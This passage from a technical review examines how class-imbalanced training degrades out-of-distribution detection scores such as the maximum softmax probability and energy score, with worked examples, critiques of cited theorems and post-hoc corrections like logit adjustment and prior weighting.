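These results compare the scores with each other but can't show how far they decline, because none of the networks has a counterpart trained on balanced data. Even the network with the log-prior adjustment isn't an ordinary classifier. It reached 84% accuracy on CIFAR10-LT, compared with 73% for the ordinary ResNet-18 of Choi and colleagues. Its better detection could come from the adjustment, the longer training or the choice of OOD sets.

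The choice between the two scores affects AUROC less than long-tailed training data does. For an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR10-LT, replacing the MSP with the energy score recovers 5.8 of the 14.7 AUROC points that the MSP lost. On CIFAR100-LT, it recovers 2.9 of 15.0 points.

### Balanced tests and unbalanced use

All the before-and-after results on CIFAR use a balanced test set. Few deployed systems would receive inputs from each class equally often, and this difference between testing and deployment affects both metrics.

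For a fixed threshold, let $a_c$ be the share of images from class $c$ that the detector accepts, and $w_c$ the share of ID inputs that belong to that class. The overall acceptance rate is

$$a = \sum_c w_c\, a_c$$

Suppose the inputs to a deployed system are about as imbalanced as CIFAR10-LT, so the three rarest classes make up 2% of them. The acceptance rates in this example are invented:

| Classes | Share of inputs in use | Share of balanced test set | Accepted |
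|---|---|---|---|
| Seven most common | 98% | 70% | 96% |
| Three rarest | 2% | 30% | 46% |

In use, the detector accepts 0.98 × 96% + 0.02 × 46% = 95% of ID inputs, as intended, but it rejects more than half of the horses, ships and trucks. Even if it rejected all of them, it would still accept 94% of ID inputs overall.

On the balanced test set, the same threshold accepts only 0.70 × 96% + 0.30 × 46% = 81% of ID images. To reach 95% there, a tester has to lower the threshold, which also lets in more OOD images. An FPR95 measured on a balanced test set can therefore be worse than the one users would get after setting the threshold on their own data. Those users' higher threshold improves OOD detection but also rejects more images from the rare classes.

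A balanced test set offers some protection against this problem, but less as the number of classes grows. If the overall acceptance rate is 95%, a class with share $w$ must have an acceptance rate of at least

$$1 - \frac{0.05}{w}$$

because at worst all the rejected images belong to that class. With ten equally common classes, the minimum is 50%. With twenty or more it is zero. On the balanced CIFAR-100 test set, a detector could reject five entire classes and still report 95%.

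The AUROC is also a weighted average, $\sum_c w_c A_c$, where $A_c$ is the AUROC when only images from class $c$ count as ID and $w_c$ is that class's share of the ID inputs. In another invented example, $A_c$ averages 88% over the seven common classes and 52% over the three rare ones. The overall AUROC is then 77% on the balanced test set but 87% on a stream of inputs with the training proportions, so the same network can look either badly damaged or nearly intact. If the damage falls mainly on the rare classes, the published averages are too pessimistic about a typical input and too optimistic about an input from a rare class, such as a truck.

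*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) gives theoretical and practical reasons to expect such an uneven pattern. Its theorem states that, after imbalanced training, the expected negative energy on a balanced test set is higher for the majority class than for the minority class. A single threshold on that score will then tend to reject more minority images. The paper also describes a related problem in conformal prediction, which gives each input a set of labels meant to include the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. After imbalanced training, sets based on softmax scores include the correct label less often than the chosen rate for minority classes.

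Averages over typical inputs are a poor guide in medicine. In *MARVEL*, Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) work with retinal, skin and tissue images, and want a detector to refer unfamiliar cases to a clinician. They warn that networks trained on imbalanced data often mistake rare conditions for OOD images, and vice versa. To plan its staffing, a hospital needs to know how many referrals to expect, so its test set should have the same mix of conditions as its patients. To find out whether the system works for people with a rare disease, it needs the acceptance rate for that disease.

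The rate at which a detector accepts images from a rare class is hard to measure on CIFAR10-LT. Setting aside a tenth of the dataset to choose a threshold gives about 1,240 images, of which five are trucks. If the detector accepts half of all trucks, there is a 19% chance that it will accept at least four of those five.

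## Why are rare known classes rejected and unknown inputs accepted?

Imbalanced training leads detectors to reject many images from rare classes and to accept OOD images that the classifier assigns to common classes. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, counted both errors by class on CIFAR10-LT. They tested outlier exposure, the energy loss and PASCL, a method that pushes the features of rare-class images away from those of outliers. They set each detector's threshold to reject 95% of OOD images.

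With all three detectors, the wrongly rejected ID images came disproportionately from the tail classes, and the wrongly accepted OOD images disproportionately received head-class labels. The test set has 1,000 images of every class, so the tail classes' large share of these rejections isn't due to having more test images.

Liu and colleagues found that the predicted labels for correctly rejected OOD images were spread almost evenly over the ten classes. The network gave these labels low probabilities, averaging 0.11 to 0.16 with outlier exposure and 0.25 to 0.39 with the energy loss. The preference for head classes therefore shows up mainly in the OOD images with high scores, which the detectors are most likely to accept.

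### Evidence from features and class groups

The tail-class errors are also visible in the network's features. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with outlier exposure on CIFAR10-LT and plotted its features for 100 test images per class and 100 OOD images. Horses and ships overlapped heavily with the OOD images, while airplanes, automobiles and birds were separate from them. After training on the balanced CIFAR-10, all ten classes were well separated from the OOD images. They attribute the overlap to the network being trained on few tail-class images, which leads it to give them low-confidence predictions, as it does OOD images.

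Outlier exposure probably makes this worse, because it trains the network to give low confidence to many extra images. Liu and colleagues use training batches of 256 ID images and 256 outliers. With the class sizes of CIFAR10-LT, each batch would contain about one truck. An ordinary classifier is trained without these outliers, so the error counts and the feature plot don't show how severe the problem is for its MSP or energy score.

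Jiang and colleagues did study ordinary classifiers, but their results by class group are for GradNorm, the gradient-based score that held up best under imbalance. They compared each group of ImageNet classes separately with OOD images, using a ResNet-101 trained on their most imbalanced subset. Averaging their results over the four OOD sets gives:

| Class group | Training images per class | AUROC | FPR95 |
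|---|---|---|---|
| Head | more than 100 | 69.1% | 76.5% |
| Middle | 20 to 100 | 71.9% | 78.8% |
| Tail | fewer than 20 | 72.0% | 83.0% |

FPR95 here is the share of OOD images accepted by a threshold that keeps 95% of the group's images. FPR95 is worst for the tail classes, yet their AUROC is slightly better than that of the head classes. GradNorm evidently gives very low scores to some tail-class images but not to most.

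Jiang and colleagues plotted the distributions of MSP and energy scores and concluded from the plots that both scores confuse tail classes with OOD images, but they gave no error rates by class for either score.

### How the class prior changes the MSP

A network trained on imbalanced data learns a prior that favors the classes common in training. This prior helps it classify images drawn in the same class proportions, but it distorts the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

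Suppose a network knows only airplanes and trucks and has learned the exact class probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the odds of "truck" are

$$\frac{p_{\text{truck}}}{p_{\text{airplane}}} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{truck})}{p(x \mid \text{airplane})} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{truck}}}{\pi_{\text{airplane}}}$$

A certain picture of a truck is 100 times as likely under the truck class as under the airplane class. With equal priors, its odds are 100 to 1. If the training set has 100 airplanes for every truck, the two factors cancel and the odds are even. A mushroom that is equally likely under both classes goes the other way:

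| Picture | MSP, equal priors | MSP, priors 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.990 | 0.500 |
| Mushroom | 0.500 | 0.990 |
| Airplane | 0.990 | 0.9999 |

A threshold of 0.8 gives three correct decisions when the priors are equal, but with priors of 100 to 1 it rejects the truck and accepts the mushroom as an airplane. The prior alone causes both errors, even though the network has learned the two classes perfectly.

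Imbalanced training lowers the scores of ambiguous truck images more than those of clear ones. A truck image that is 10,000 times as likely under its own class as under the competing class still has an MSP of 0.990 after imbalanced training. Only less typical truck images score as low as unfamiliar images, which would affect FPR95 more than AUROC.

The same calculation works for any number of classes. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (Zhu, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a study of long-tailed classification, proves that changing the prior of class $k$ from $\pi_k$ to $\hat\pi_k$ has the same effect as adding $\log(\hat\pi_k/\pi_k)$ to its logit. The proof assumes that the images within each class stay the same and only the class proportions change. Real long-tailed training breaks this assumption in one respect, because 50 truck images show much less of the variety among trucks than 5,000 do.

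### Do unfamiliar images receive the class priors?

The mushroom's probabilities in the example are the class priors, 0.990 and 0.010. Jiang and colleagues present a theorem that this holds for every OOD input:

$$\text{softmax}(x) = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K)$$

They contrast this with the MSP, which is lowest when all the class probabilities are equal. Under the MSP, a uniform output is therefore the clearest sign of an OOD input, but the theorem implies that an OOD input should produce the class priors, which are uniform only if the classes are balanced.

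The theorem assumes that OOD images and ID labels are statistically independent. Jiang and colleagues justify this with diagrams of how images are generated. In these diagrams, known classes generate ID images and unknown classes generate OOD images, possibly in a shared style, as with handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. Under this assumption, knowing an OOD image doesn't change the probabilities of the ID labels, so they remain at their priors.

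This statement doesn't necessarily hold for the network's output. The label of a randomly drawn training image is independent of an unrelated photograph of a mushroom, but the softmax estimates the photograph's own label, using features it may share more with some classes than with others. A CIFAR-100 pickup truck has much more in common with trucks than with birds, so there is no reason to expect its probabilities to match the priors, and training on ID images doesn't force them to.

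Taken literally, the theorem also predicts much better OOD detection than has been measured. On CIFAR10-LT, every OOD image would have an MSP of 0.403, the prior of the airplane class. Few known images would score that low in a ten-class network, so the MSP would detect OOD images almost perfectly, but its measured AUROC is only 72% to 75%. On ImageNet-LT, the largest prior is about 1.1%, so detection should be even easier, but the AUROC is 53.8%.

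OOD images must therefore often get probabilities much higher than the priors. Jiang and colleagues themselves write in their introduction that current models tend to be overconfident on unknown classes. A weaker version of the theorem is more plausible: the less an image's features favour any class, the closer its probabilities are to the priors. In that case, imbalanced training raises the scores of images whose features favour no class strongly, and other causes, such as resemblance to a known class, can raise them further.

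### The energy score if it tracks density

How class imbalance affects the energy score depends on $c(x)$, the part of the logits that is the same for all classes. If $c(x)$ is constant, the negative energy equals the log density of the training data plus a constant. In that case, making trucks rare lowers the density of truck pictures and so lowers their scores.

If the prior for airplanes is 100 times the prior for trucks, it lowers the score of a picture that fits only the truck class by log 100 = 4.6 relative to one that fits only the airplane class. Compared with equal priors, the truck picture's score is 3.9 lower and the airplane picture's is 0.7 higher.

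These shifts are large. In the 2020 example, the CIFAR-10 image's negative energy was 4.08 higher than the SVHN house number's. Suppose the CIFAR-10 image shows a truck. If the house number looks vaguely like an airplane, the relative loss of 4.6 drops the truck's score below the house number's. If the house number resembles both classes equally, its density doesn't change, and the truck's score remains higher by less than 0.2.

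This explains why trucks are rejected but not why mushrooms are accepted. A mushroom image that is equally likely under both classes has the same energy score whatever the priors. If it resembles an airplane, its score rises by up to 0.7, but the scores of real airplanes rise as much. More mushrooms would be accepted only if the user lowered the threshold to avoid rejecting trucks.

### A theorem about majority and minority classes

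The theorem in *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, which predicts a higher expected negative energy for majority classes, has a three-step proof:

1. The logit of class $y$ is approximately $\log p(x \mid y) + \log \pi_y + c(x)$.
2. The negative energy is close to the largest logit, which belongs to the correct class when the network classifies the image correctly.
3. The average of $\log p(x \mid y) + c(x)$ is about the same for both classes, so the average scores differ by the difference in log priors.

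The third step assumes that the two classes are similarly complex and that the network has learned both well. The second assumption is doubtful for a class with 5 or 50 training images.

Even if both conditions hold, the step doesn't follow. The proof allows $c(x)$ to include $-\log p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the density of the training data. For a picture that could only come from the truck class, $p(x) = \pi_{\text{truck}}\, p(x \mid \text{truck})$. If $c(x)$ is exactly $-\log p(x)$, the log prior cancels and the truck logit is zero. The airplane logit of a clear airplane picture is also zero, so the two classes have the same expected energy. The theorem therefore needs the further assumption that $c(x)$ has about the same average for both classes.

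The experiment fits the theorem's conclusion. After training on balanced CIFAR-100, the negative energies of test images had similar distributions for all groups of classes. After imbalanced training, they were lower for the minority classes. In this version of CIFAR-100-LT, the size of class $j$ is proportional to $e^{-0.03j}$, so the largest class is about 20 times the size of the smallest. The theorem would predict a difference of about 3 between the negative energies of those two classes, and 4.6 on the standard benchmarks, where the ratio is 100.

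The prior isn't the only possible reason for the lower scores. The same paper shows that negative energy tends to be lower for images that are harder to classify. In one CIFAR-100 example, an easy image has a negative energy of 32.49, while a misclassified image whose correct class ranks 27th has 14.08. Their MSPs are nearly identical, at 1.0 and 0.998. Networks misclassify tail-class images more often, so tail-class images would score lower on average even if the log prior had no direct effect. The experiment on minority classes has no OOD images, so it can't show whether the scores of unfamiliar images rise.

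### The energy score if the average logit is constant

Both errors appear in the energy score if the average logit, rather than $c(x)$, is the same for every image, as ordinary training with weight decay tends to make it. In a two-class network, the energy score then ranks images exactly as the MSP does. With an average logit of zero, the three pictures have these negative energies:

| Picture | Equal priors | Priors 100 to 1 |
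|---|---|---|
| Truck | 2.31 | 0.69 |
| Mushroom | 0.69 | 2.31 |
| Airplane | 2.31 | 4.61 |

The mushroom now scores as more in-distribution than the truck, as it did with the MSP. Unlike in the density account, the log priors must average zero across the classes. The airplane logit rises by 2.3 and the truck logit falls by 2.3, so the mushroom gets a high airplane logit.

An experiment by Jiang and colleagues makes it possible to check which assumption is closer to the truth. They wanted to know why GradNorm is less sensitive to imbalance than other scores, so they removed its gradient step and used only the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the uniform distribution $u$ and the softmax probabilities $p$. This divergence measures how far the probabilities are from uniform. Written in terms of the energy, it is

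$$D_{\text{KL}}(u \,\|\, p) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k - \log K = -E(x) - \bar z - \log K$$

where $\bar z$ is the average logit. The divergence is therefore the negative energy with the average logit taken out. If the average logit varied in a way that mattered for detection, the two scores would perform differently.

They hardly do. These are the average AUROCs on the four OOD sets for the ResNet-101:

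| Tail index | Energy | Divergence from uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.12% | 62.04% |
| 4 | 63.55% | 63.54% |
| 6 | 63.63% | 63.50% |
| 8 | 59.93% | 60.03% |

The two scores' average AUROCs differ by less than 0.15 points at all seven levels of imbalance, and by less than half a point on every OOD set. This is strong evidence that the average logit contributes almost nothing here, although the two scores may still rank some images differently. In these networks, the energy score behaves like a measure of how uneven the class probabilities are, and imbalanced training distorts those probabilities for both rare and unfamiliar images.

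This also helps explain why the energy score has no built-in protection against imbalance. It avoids the softmax's division by the sum of exponentials, but the logits already include the class prior.

### How the prior enters the final layer

In terms of the length of its weight vector, the logit of class $k$ is

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k = \lVert w_k \rVert\, \lVert h \rVert \cos\varphi_k + b_k$$

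where $\varphi_k$ is the angle between the weights and the features, and the constant $b_k$ is called the bias. A network can favour a common class through a larger bias or through longer weight vectors. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that networks trained on imbalanced data have longer weight vectors for head classes than for tail classes.

The simplest way for a network to represent the priors is through the biases, which add the same amount to a class's logit for every image. Longer weight vectors have a different effect, because they multiply whatever resemblance an image has to the class. In this invented example, all features have a length of 5 and the biases are zero. The truck picture matches the truck weights well, with a cosine of 0.9, and the mushroom matches the airplane weights moderately, with a cosine of 0.5. Each picture's other logit is zero, and the truck weights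 have a length of 1:

| Length of airplane weights | Picture | Largest logit | MSP | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Truck | 4.5 | 0.989 | 4.51 |
| 1 | Mushroom | 2.5 | 0.924 | 2.58 |
| 2 | Truck | 4.5 | 0.989 | 4.51 |
| 2 | Mushroom | 5.0 | 0.993 | 5.01 |

Doubling the length of the airplane weights gives the mushroom a higher softmax score and a higher energy score than the truck. Unlike the priors in the earlier example, longer weights help an unfamiliar image get accepted only if its features point at least partly towards a head class. That would fit the error counts of Liu and colleagues, in which the accepted OOD images leaned towards the head classes but the rejected ones didn't.

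The preference for head classes begins with the first training steps. Zhu and colleagues analyse a simplified network that initially gives all $K$ classes equal probability and whose features all have the same positive value. They prove that the first update to each weight of class $c$ is proportional to

$$K n_c - N$$

where $n_c$ is the number of images in the class and $N$ is the total. For CIFAR10-LT this is 10 × 5,000 − 12,406 = 37,594 for airplanes and 10 × 50 − 12,406 = −11,906 for trucks. Only airplanes, automobiles and birds have more images than the average class, so training initially raises their weights and lowers those of the other seven classes. With balanced classes, the expression is zero for all of them.

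In this simplified network, the update raises the airplane weights even for general features unrelated to airplanes. An unfamiliar photograph with those features would then receive a higher airplane logit. Later training can undo some of this effect because the network must also learn to distinguish airplanes from trucks. The theorem describes only the start of training.

Zhu and colleagues also measured the preference at the end of training. They averaged the probability that each class received over all training images and compared it with the class's actual share of those images. The table gives the relative difference for ordinary softmax training, with an imbalance ratio of 100 for the two CIFAR sets:

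| Training set | Head | Middle | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-LT | +0.8% | −2.5% | −20.1% |
| CIFAR100-LT | +3.8% | −17.7% | −71.6% |
| ImageNet-LT | +0.5% | −1.5% | −12.9% |

A network that had learned the priors exactly would have zeros throughout, but the tail classes of CIFAR100-LT received less than a third of the probability their frequency warranted, even on the training images. The log priors in the worked examples may therefore understate the disadvantage of rare classes.

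These measurements show that the final layer favours the head classes. None of them involves OOD images, so they don't show how much of the loss in detection comes from the biases, the weight lengths or the features.

### The bias factor for detectors trained with outliers

A detector trained with outliers can estimate something that an ordinary classifier doesn't, namely the probability $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ that an image is ID. Liu and colleagues derive a formula for how this probability would change if the classes were balanced:

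$$p^{\text{bal}}(\text{in} \mid x) = \beta(x)\, p(\text{in} \mid x), \qquad \beta(x) = \sum_y \gamma_y(x)\, \frac{p_y}{\pi_y}$$

Here $p_y$ is the softmax probability of class $y$, and $\gamma_y(x)$ is $1/K$ times the ratio between the densities of $x$ within class $y$ under balanced and imbalanced data. If balancing the dataset changes only the class proportions, this ratio is 1, so $\gamma_y(x)$ is $1/K$.

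On CIFAR10-LT, $\beta(x)$ is then 24.8 for an image the classifier is certain is a truck and 0.25 for one it is certain is an airplane. An imbalanced detector therefore underestimates the probability that the truck is ID and overestimates it for anything that looks like an airplane.

The formula can't be right as it stands, because it can produce probabilities greater than 1. If the detector gives the truck a probability of 0.5, multiplying by 24.8 gives 12.4. The proof wrongly assumes that balancing the classes leaves the overall density $p(x)$ unchanged. Adding trucks to the dataset makes truck images more common, so the density must change.

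Allowing for this gives a similar result in which $\beta(x)$ multiplies the odds instead of the probability:

$$\frac{p^{\text{bal}}(\text{in} \mid x)}{1 - p^{\text{bal}}(\text{in} \mid x)} = \beta(x)\, \frac{p(\text{in} \mid x)}{1 - p(\text{in} \mid x)}$$

This holds if the proportion of ID to OOD images and the images within each class stay the same. A probability of 0.5 then becomes 0.96 for the truck and 0.20 for the image that resembles an airplane. Both corrections agree in direction with the original theorem.

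Liu and colleagues treat $\gamma_y(x)$ as unknown and have the network learn it during training, with a penalty whenever the corrected probability exceeds 1. The learned values were higher for head classes than for tail classes, which partly offsets the division by the prior. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to the small number of tail-class images, which cover only part of the real variety and lead the model to overestimate their density.

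Their experiments suggest that the priors alone explain little of the problem in these detectors. The baseline, a network with an extra output that separates ID images from outliers, reached an AUROC of 90.06% on CIFAR10-LT. Multiplying its probabilities by $\beta(x)$ with a constant $\gamma$ raised this only to 90.34%. Using a constant $\gamma$ during training lowered it to 89.75%, while a learned $\gamma_y(x)$ raised it to 92.23%.

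The results don't settle whether the theorem identified the right cause. The correction in the first test multiplied the probability instead of the odds, which can produce a different ranking. The learned $\gamma_y(x)$ can take almost any form, so its success might come from helping the network in ways unrelated to the priors.

### Too few examples to learn from

The priors can't explain everything, because the network also has fewer images of rare classes to learn from. Zhu and colleagues measured recall, the share of a class's images that the network classifies correctly, on both training and test images. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-LT, head-class recall was high on both, but tail-class recall was only about half as high on test images as on training images.

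The prior can't be the whole reason for the drop, because it is the same for both sets of images. A network can recognise the few trucks it has trained on by details that other trucks lack. A new truck then produces weaker or less typical features, and its logits resemble those of an unfamiliar image. This should make tail classes overlap with OOD images, as Wang and colleagues found.

The two causes can also reinforce each other. In the two-class example, a truck that was 10,000 times as likely under its own class as under the other had an MSP of 0.990 after imbalanced training. If poor features reduce that factor to 100, the MSP falls to 0.500. Adding log 100 to the truck logit would cancel the prior and bring the MSP back to 0.990, but the factor would still be 100 instead of 10,000.

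## Can the scores be corrected without retraining?

Correcting the scores of a trained network can offset its preference for common classes, but it can't add features that the network never learned for rare ones. The simplest method is post-hoc logit adjustment, which subtracts the logarithm of the class prior from each logit:

$$\tilde z_k = z_k - \tau \log \pi_k$$

The coefficient $\tau$ controls the strength of the correction. Setting $\tau = 1$ removes exactly the log prior that Bayes' rule adds. With CIFAR10-LT's priors, this raises every truck logit by 5.5 and every airplane logit by 0.9. The detector then computes the MSP or energy score from the adjusted logits.

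In the two-class example, where the network has learned the exact probabilities for priors of 100 to 1, this works perfectly. The energies assume that the original logits average zero:

| Score | Truck | Mushroom | Airplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, original logits | 0.500 | 0.990 | 0.9999 |
| MSP, adjusted logits | 0.990 | 0.500 | 0.990 |
| Negative energy, original logits | 0.69 | 2.31 | 4.61 |
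| Negative energy, adjusted logits | 4.63 | 3.01 | 4.63 |

Real networks don't learn exact probabilities. Zhu and colleagues note that the method depends on the quality and calibration of the logits, and that setting the coefficient $\tau$ to a value other than 1 can compensate for poor calibration. Users can choose $\tau$ by measuring accuracy on held-out ID images, but the value that gives the highest accuracy may not be the best for detection.

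A constant for each class also can't fully correct the bias of a network whose weight vectors are longer for common classes. In the network whose airplane weights are twice as long as its truck weights, a clear airplane has an airplane logit of 9.0 and a truck logit of 0, while an unfamiliar image that moderately resembles a truck has logits of 0 and 2.5. Their MSPs are 0.9999 and 0.924, so the airplane correctly scores higher. Adding 4.6 to every truck logit changes the MSPs to 0.988 and 0.9992, and the unfamiliar image now scores higher. The airplane still has the higher energy score, at 9.0 against 7.1.

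*Beyond Logit Adjustment* (2026) proves a related limit for classification. No fixed offset per class can rank two classes correctly on every image if different images need incompatible corrections.

### Dividing by the prior

Jiang and colleagues came close to testing log-prior subtraction for OOD detection. They divided each class probability by its prior and used the largest result:

$$S(x) = \max_k \frac{p_k}{\pi_k}$$

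These are the AUROCs for the ResNet-101 trained on their most imbalanced ImageNet subset:

| OOD set | MSP | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 63.95% | 81.76% |
| SUN | 66.60% | 57.80% |
| Places | 66.84% | 54.90% |
| Textures | 42.74% | 52.01% |
| Average | 60.03% | 61.62% |

The average FPR95 fell from 95.4% to 87.1%. Jiang and colleagues consider this a very good result, but the score got much worse on both sets of scenes.

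The ratio differs from the MSP of the adjusted logits because the probabilities no longer add up to 1 after the division. A ratio can't exceed $1/\pi_k$, which is 101 for trucks in the two-class example but only 1.01 for airplanes. The clear airplane scores 1.01, barely more than the mushroom's 1.00, while an unfamiliar image with a truck probability of 2% scores 2.02. Computing the softmax again after the adjustment removes this difference in limits, so the mixed results don't show how well the MSP or energy score would work on adjusted logits.

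Subtracting log-priors from the logits affects detection more directly if the network has an extra output for outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning* (2023) introduces COCL, which sets the prior of this outlier class to 1. Since log 1 = 0, the outlier logit stays the same while all the known-class logits rise, especially those of rare classes. At $\tau = 1$ on CIFAR10-LT, the truck logit rises by 5.5 and the airplane logit by 0.9, so the network is less likely to mistake a truck for an outlier. An ordinary classifier has no outlier logit, so adjusting its logits can't have this effect.

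### Subtracting the prior from the probabilities

The main proposals from Jiang and colleagues follow from their theorem that an OOD image's probabilities equal the class priors. For the MSP, they subtract the prior from each probability:

$$S(x) = \max_k (p_k - \pi_k)$$

The differences add up to zero, so the largest is positive unless every probability equals its prior. In that case, the image gets the lowest possible score, 0. In the two-class example, the truck scores 0.490, the airplane 0.010 and the mushroom 0.

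The correction hardly changed the results on imbalanced ImageNet. On ResNet-101, the average AUROC rose from 60.03% to 60.71% and the FPR95 fell from 95.4% to 94.5%. On MobileNet, the AUROC rose by only a quarter of a point.

The effect is small because there are so many classes. With 1,000 classes, the average prior is 0.001, and even the largest class in the standard ImageNet-LT has a prior of only 0.011. Subtracting such small priors can reorder two images only if their scores were already close. For example, an image with an MSP of 0.52 still ranks above one with 0.50, whichever classes the model predicts for them.

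Larger priors have a larger effect, but they don't necessarily improve detection. When Jiang and colleagues tested the correction on an imbalanced CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the FPR95 improved from 78.5% to 72.9%, but the AUROC fell from 81.8% to 74.8%. With the datasets swapped, the AUROC fell from 68.5% to 67.8% and the FPR95 barely changed.

The drop on CIFAR-10 probably comes from the low maximum score for common classes. An image predicted as class $k$ can score at most $1-\pi_k$, which is 0.597 for airplanes and 0.996 for trucks under the CIFAR10-LT priors. An unfamiliar image with a truck probability of 0.7 therefore scores higher than every correctly classified airplane, even one with an airplane probability close to 1.

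### Weighting the energy score

The energy score doesn't compare the probabilities with a uniform distribution explicitly, so Jiang and colleagues multiply it by a weight instead. The weight is smaller for images whose probabilities are closer to the priors:

$$S(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k} \times \left(1 - \frac{p \cdot \pi}{\lVert p \rVert\, \lVert \pi \rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the probability and prior vectors. It is 1 when the two vectors match, which makes the weight and the score zero.

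The printed formula has a minus sign before the logarithm, which must be a mistake if high scores mean ID, as they do elsewhere in the paper. The logarithm is typically positive, so the minus sign would give the highest possible score to images that match the priors. The paper's plots of the unweighted score show positive values, mostly between 10 and 25, so they use the negative energy. However, the plots of the weighted score show mostly negative values, so the experiments may have used a somewhat different formula.

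The gains on the most imbalanced subset are much larger than those for the MSP:

| Network | AUROC, energy | AUROC, weighted | FPR95, energy | FPR95, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 59.93% | 73.02% | 95.30% | 78.75% |
| ResNet-50 | 60.96% | 77.87% | 94.75% | 71.51% |
| MobileNet | 69.84% | 74.89% | 86.39% | 77.08% |

Replacing the cosine with other similarity measures also improved the ResNet-101, with average AUROCs between 67.4% and 73.7%. The method doesn't require class labels, because averaging the network's predicted probabilities over the training images gives an estimate of the priors that works equally well.

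The energy score contributes little to these gains. On the ResNet-101, the weight alone reached an average AUROC of 77.65% and an FPR95 of 72.66%, both better than the weighted energy score. Multiplying ODIN by the weight gave an AUROC of 77.73%, almost the same as the weight alone, because ODIN's scores at a temperature of 1,000 are nearly equal for all images. The weight's success supports the weaker version of the theorem, in which the probabilities of unfamiliar images tend to be closer to the priors than those of known images.

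These results depend on which classes are rare. When Jiang and colleagues drew the rare classes at random ten times, at the same degree of imbalance, the weight alone averaged an AUROC of 65.5%. That was better than the MSP and the energy score but worse than unmodified GradNorm, at 72.4%. They didn't test the weighted energy score this way, so its large gains may also depend on a favourable choice of rare classes.

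### The cost to common classes

A confident prediction of a common class also resembles the priors, so the weight lowers its score too. With the priors of CIFAR10-LT, the weight is 0.20 when the network assigns all the probability to "airplane" and 0.99 when it assigns it all to "truck". An airplane with a negative energy of 11 would have a weighted score of 2.2, while an unfamiliar image confidently labelled "truck" would score 6.9 with a negative energy of 7.

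The penalty is smaller when there are many classes. For a prediction that puts all its probability on class $k$, the cosine is $\pi_k/\lVert\pi\rVert$, and $\lVert\pi\rVert$ is at least $1/\sqrt{K}$. For the largest class in ImageNet-LT, the cosine is therefore at most 0.35, so the weight is at least 0.65.

Jiang and colleagues give results by class group only for GradNorm, which they corrected by replacing the uniform distribution in its formula with the priors. These are averages over the four OOD sets:

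| Class group | AUROC, original | AUROC, corrected | FPR95, original | FPR95, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 69.1% | 67.5% | 76.5% | 75.5% |
| Tail | 72.0% | 80.8% | 83.0% | 66.5% |

The correction helps the rare classes considerably, but it lowers the common classes' AUROC by 5 points on SUN and 7 on Places. The gain outweighs this loss on a balanced test set. A deployed system that mostly receives images from common classes would benefit less and could even do worse on scenes.

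The weighted energy score did slightly better than the original on near-OOD images, despite the penalty. With the imbalanced CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, its AUROC rose from 83.6% to 85.4%. With the datasets swapped, AUROC rose only from 70.9% to 71.0%, and FPR95 got slightly worse.

The correction barely affects detection on the full, balanced ImageNet. The energy score's average AUROC was 89.01% without the weight and 88.99% with it. Subtracting equal priors from the probabilities can't change how the MSP ranks images, because it lowers every score by the same amount.

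### Centring the logits

The centred energy score in *TriScore* doesn't use the class priors. It subtracts each class's average logit $\mu_k$, measured on up to 5,000 ID validation images:

$$S(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k - \mu_k}$$

If a network gives airplanes a higher logit on every image, the subtraction removes this advantage even if it doesn't equal the log prior.

*TriScore* tests the centred energy score only on four networks trained on standard ImageNet, not on long-tailed data. Centring lowered the average AUROC across these networks and five OOD sets from 81.82% to 81.27%. The largest change was a two-point drop on the ResNet-50. The paper therefore treats the centred energy as a component to combine with other signals, not a replacement for the energy score.

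The class mix of the validation images would matter for long-tailed training. These are the negative energies in the two-class example for two different validation sets:

| Picture | No centring | Equal numbers of airplanes and trucks | 100 airplanes per truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.69 | 2.31 | 4.56 |
| Mushroom | 2.31 | 0.69 | 2.27 |
| Airplane | 4.61 | 2.31 | 0.69 |

Centring works with a balanced validation set because the airplane and truck logits then average 2.3 and −2.3, which reflects only the network's bias toward airplanes. With 100 airplanes per truck, the averages are about 4.6 and −4.6, mostly because nearly all the images are airplanes. Subtracting these averages removes the evidence that an image is an airplane, so the airplane scores lower than the mushroom. An operator with long-tailed validation data would need to weight each class equally when calculating the averages,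 which requires labels and enough images of every rare class.

### Measuring distance in the features

A detector can avoid the final layer's preference for common classes by reading the features directly. It can then also use differences between images that don't affect the logits. One common method measures the Mahalanobis distance from an image's features $h$ to the average features $\mu_c$ of each class, and uses the smallest:

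$$d(x) = \min_c\, (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

The method labels an input OOD if its distance is large. The covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ describes how much features vary within the class and how they vary together. If the features vary independently, the formula divides each squared difference from the class average by that feature's variance. A difference of 3 counts as 9 for a feature with a variance of 1, but as 1 for a feature with a variance of 9.

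This distance performs poorly after imbalanced training. On the ResNet-101 that Jiang and colleagues trained on their most imbalanced subset, its average AUROC was 55.6%, below the MSP's 60.0%. Peng and colleagues found that it did no better than chance on networks trained with a log-prior adjustment, with AUROCs of 46.5% on CIFAR10-LT and 50.4% on CIFAR100-LT.

Peng and colleagues identify two causes. One is that the length of a feature vector depends on how common its class was in training. In the networks they plotted, tail-class vectors were 1.13 to 1.49 times as long as head-class vectors. The distance therefore partly reflects class frequency rather than what the image shows.

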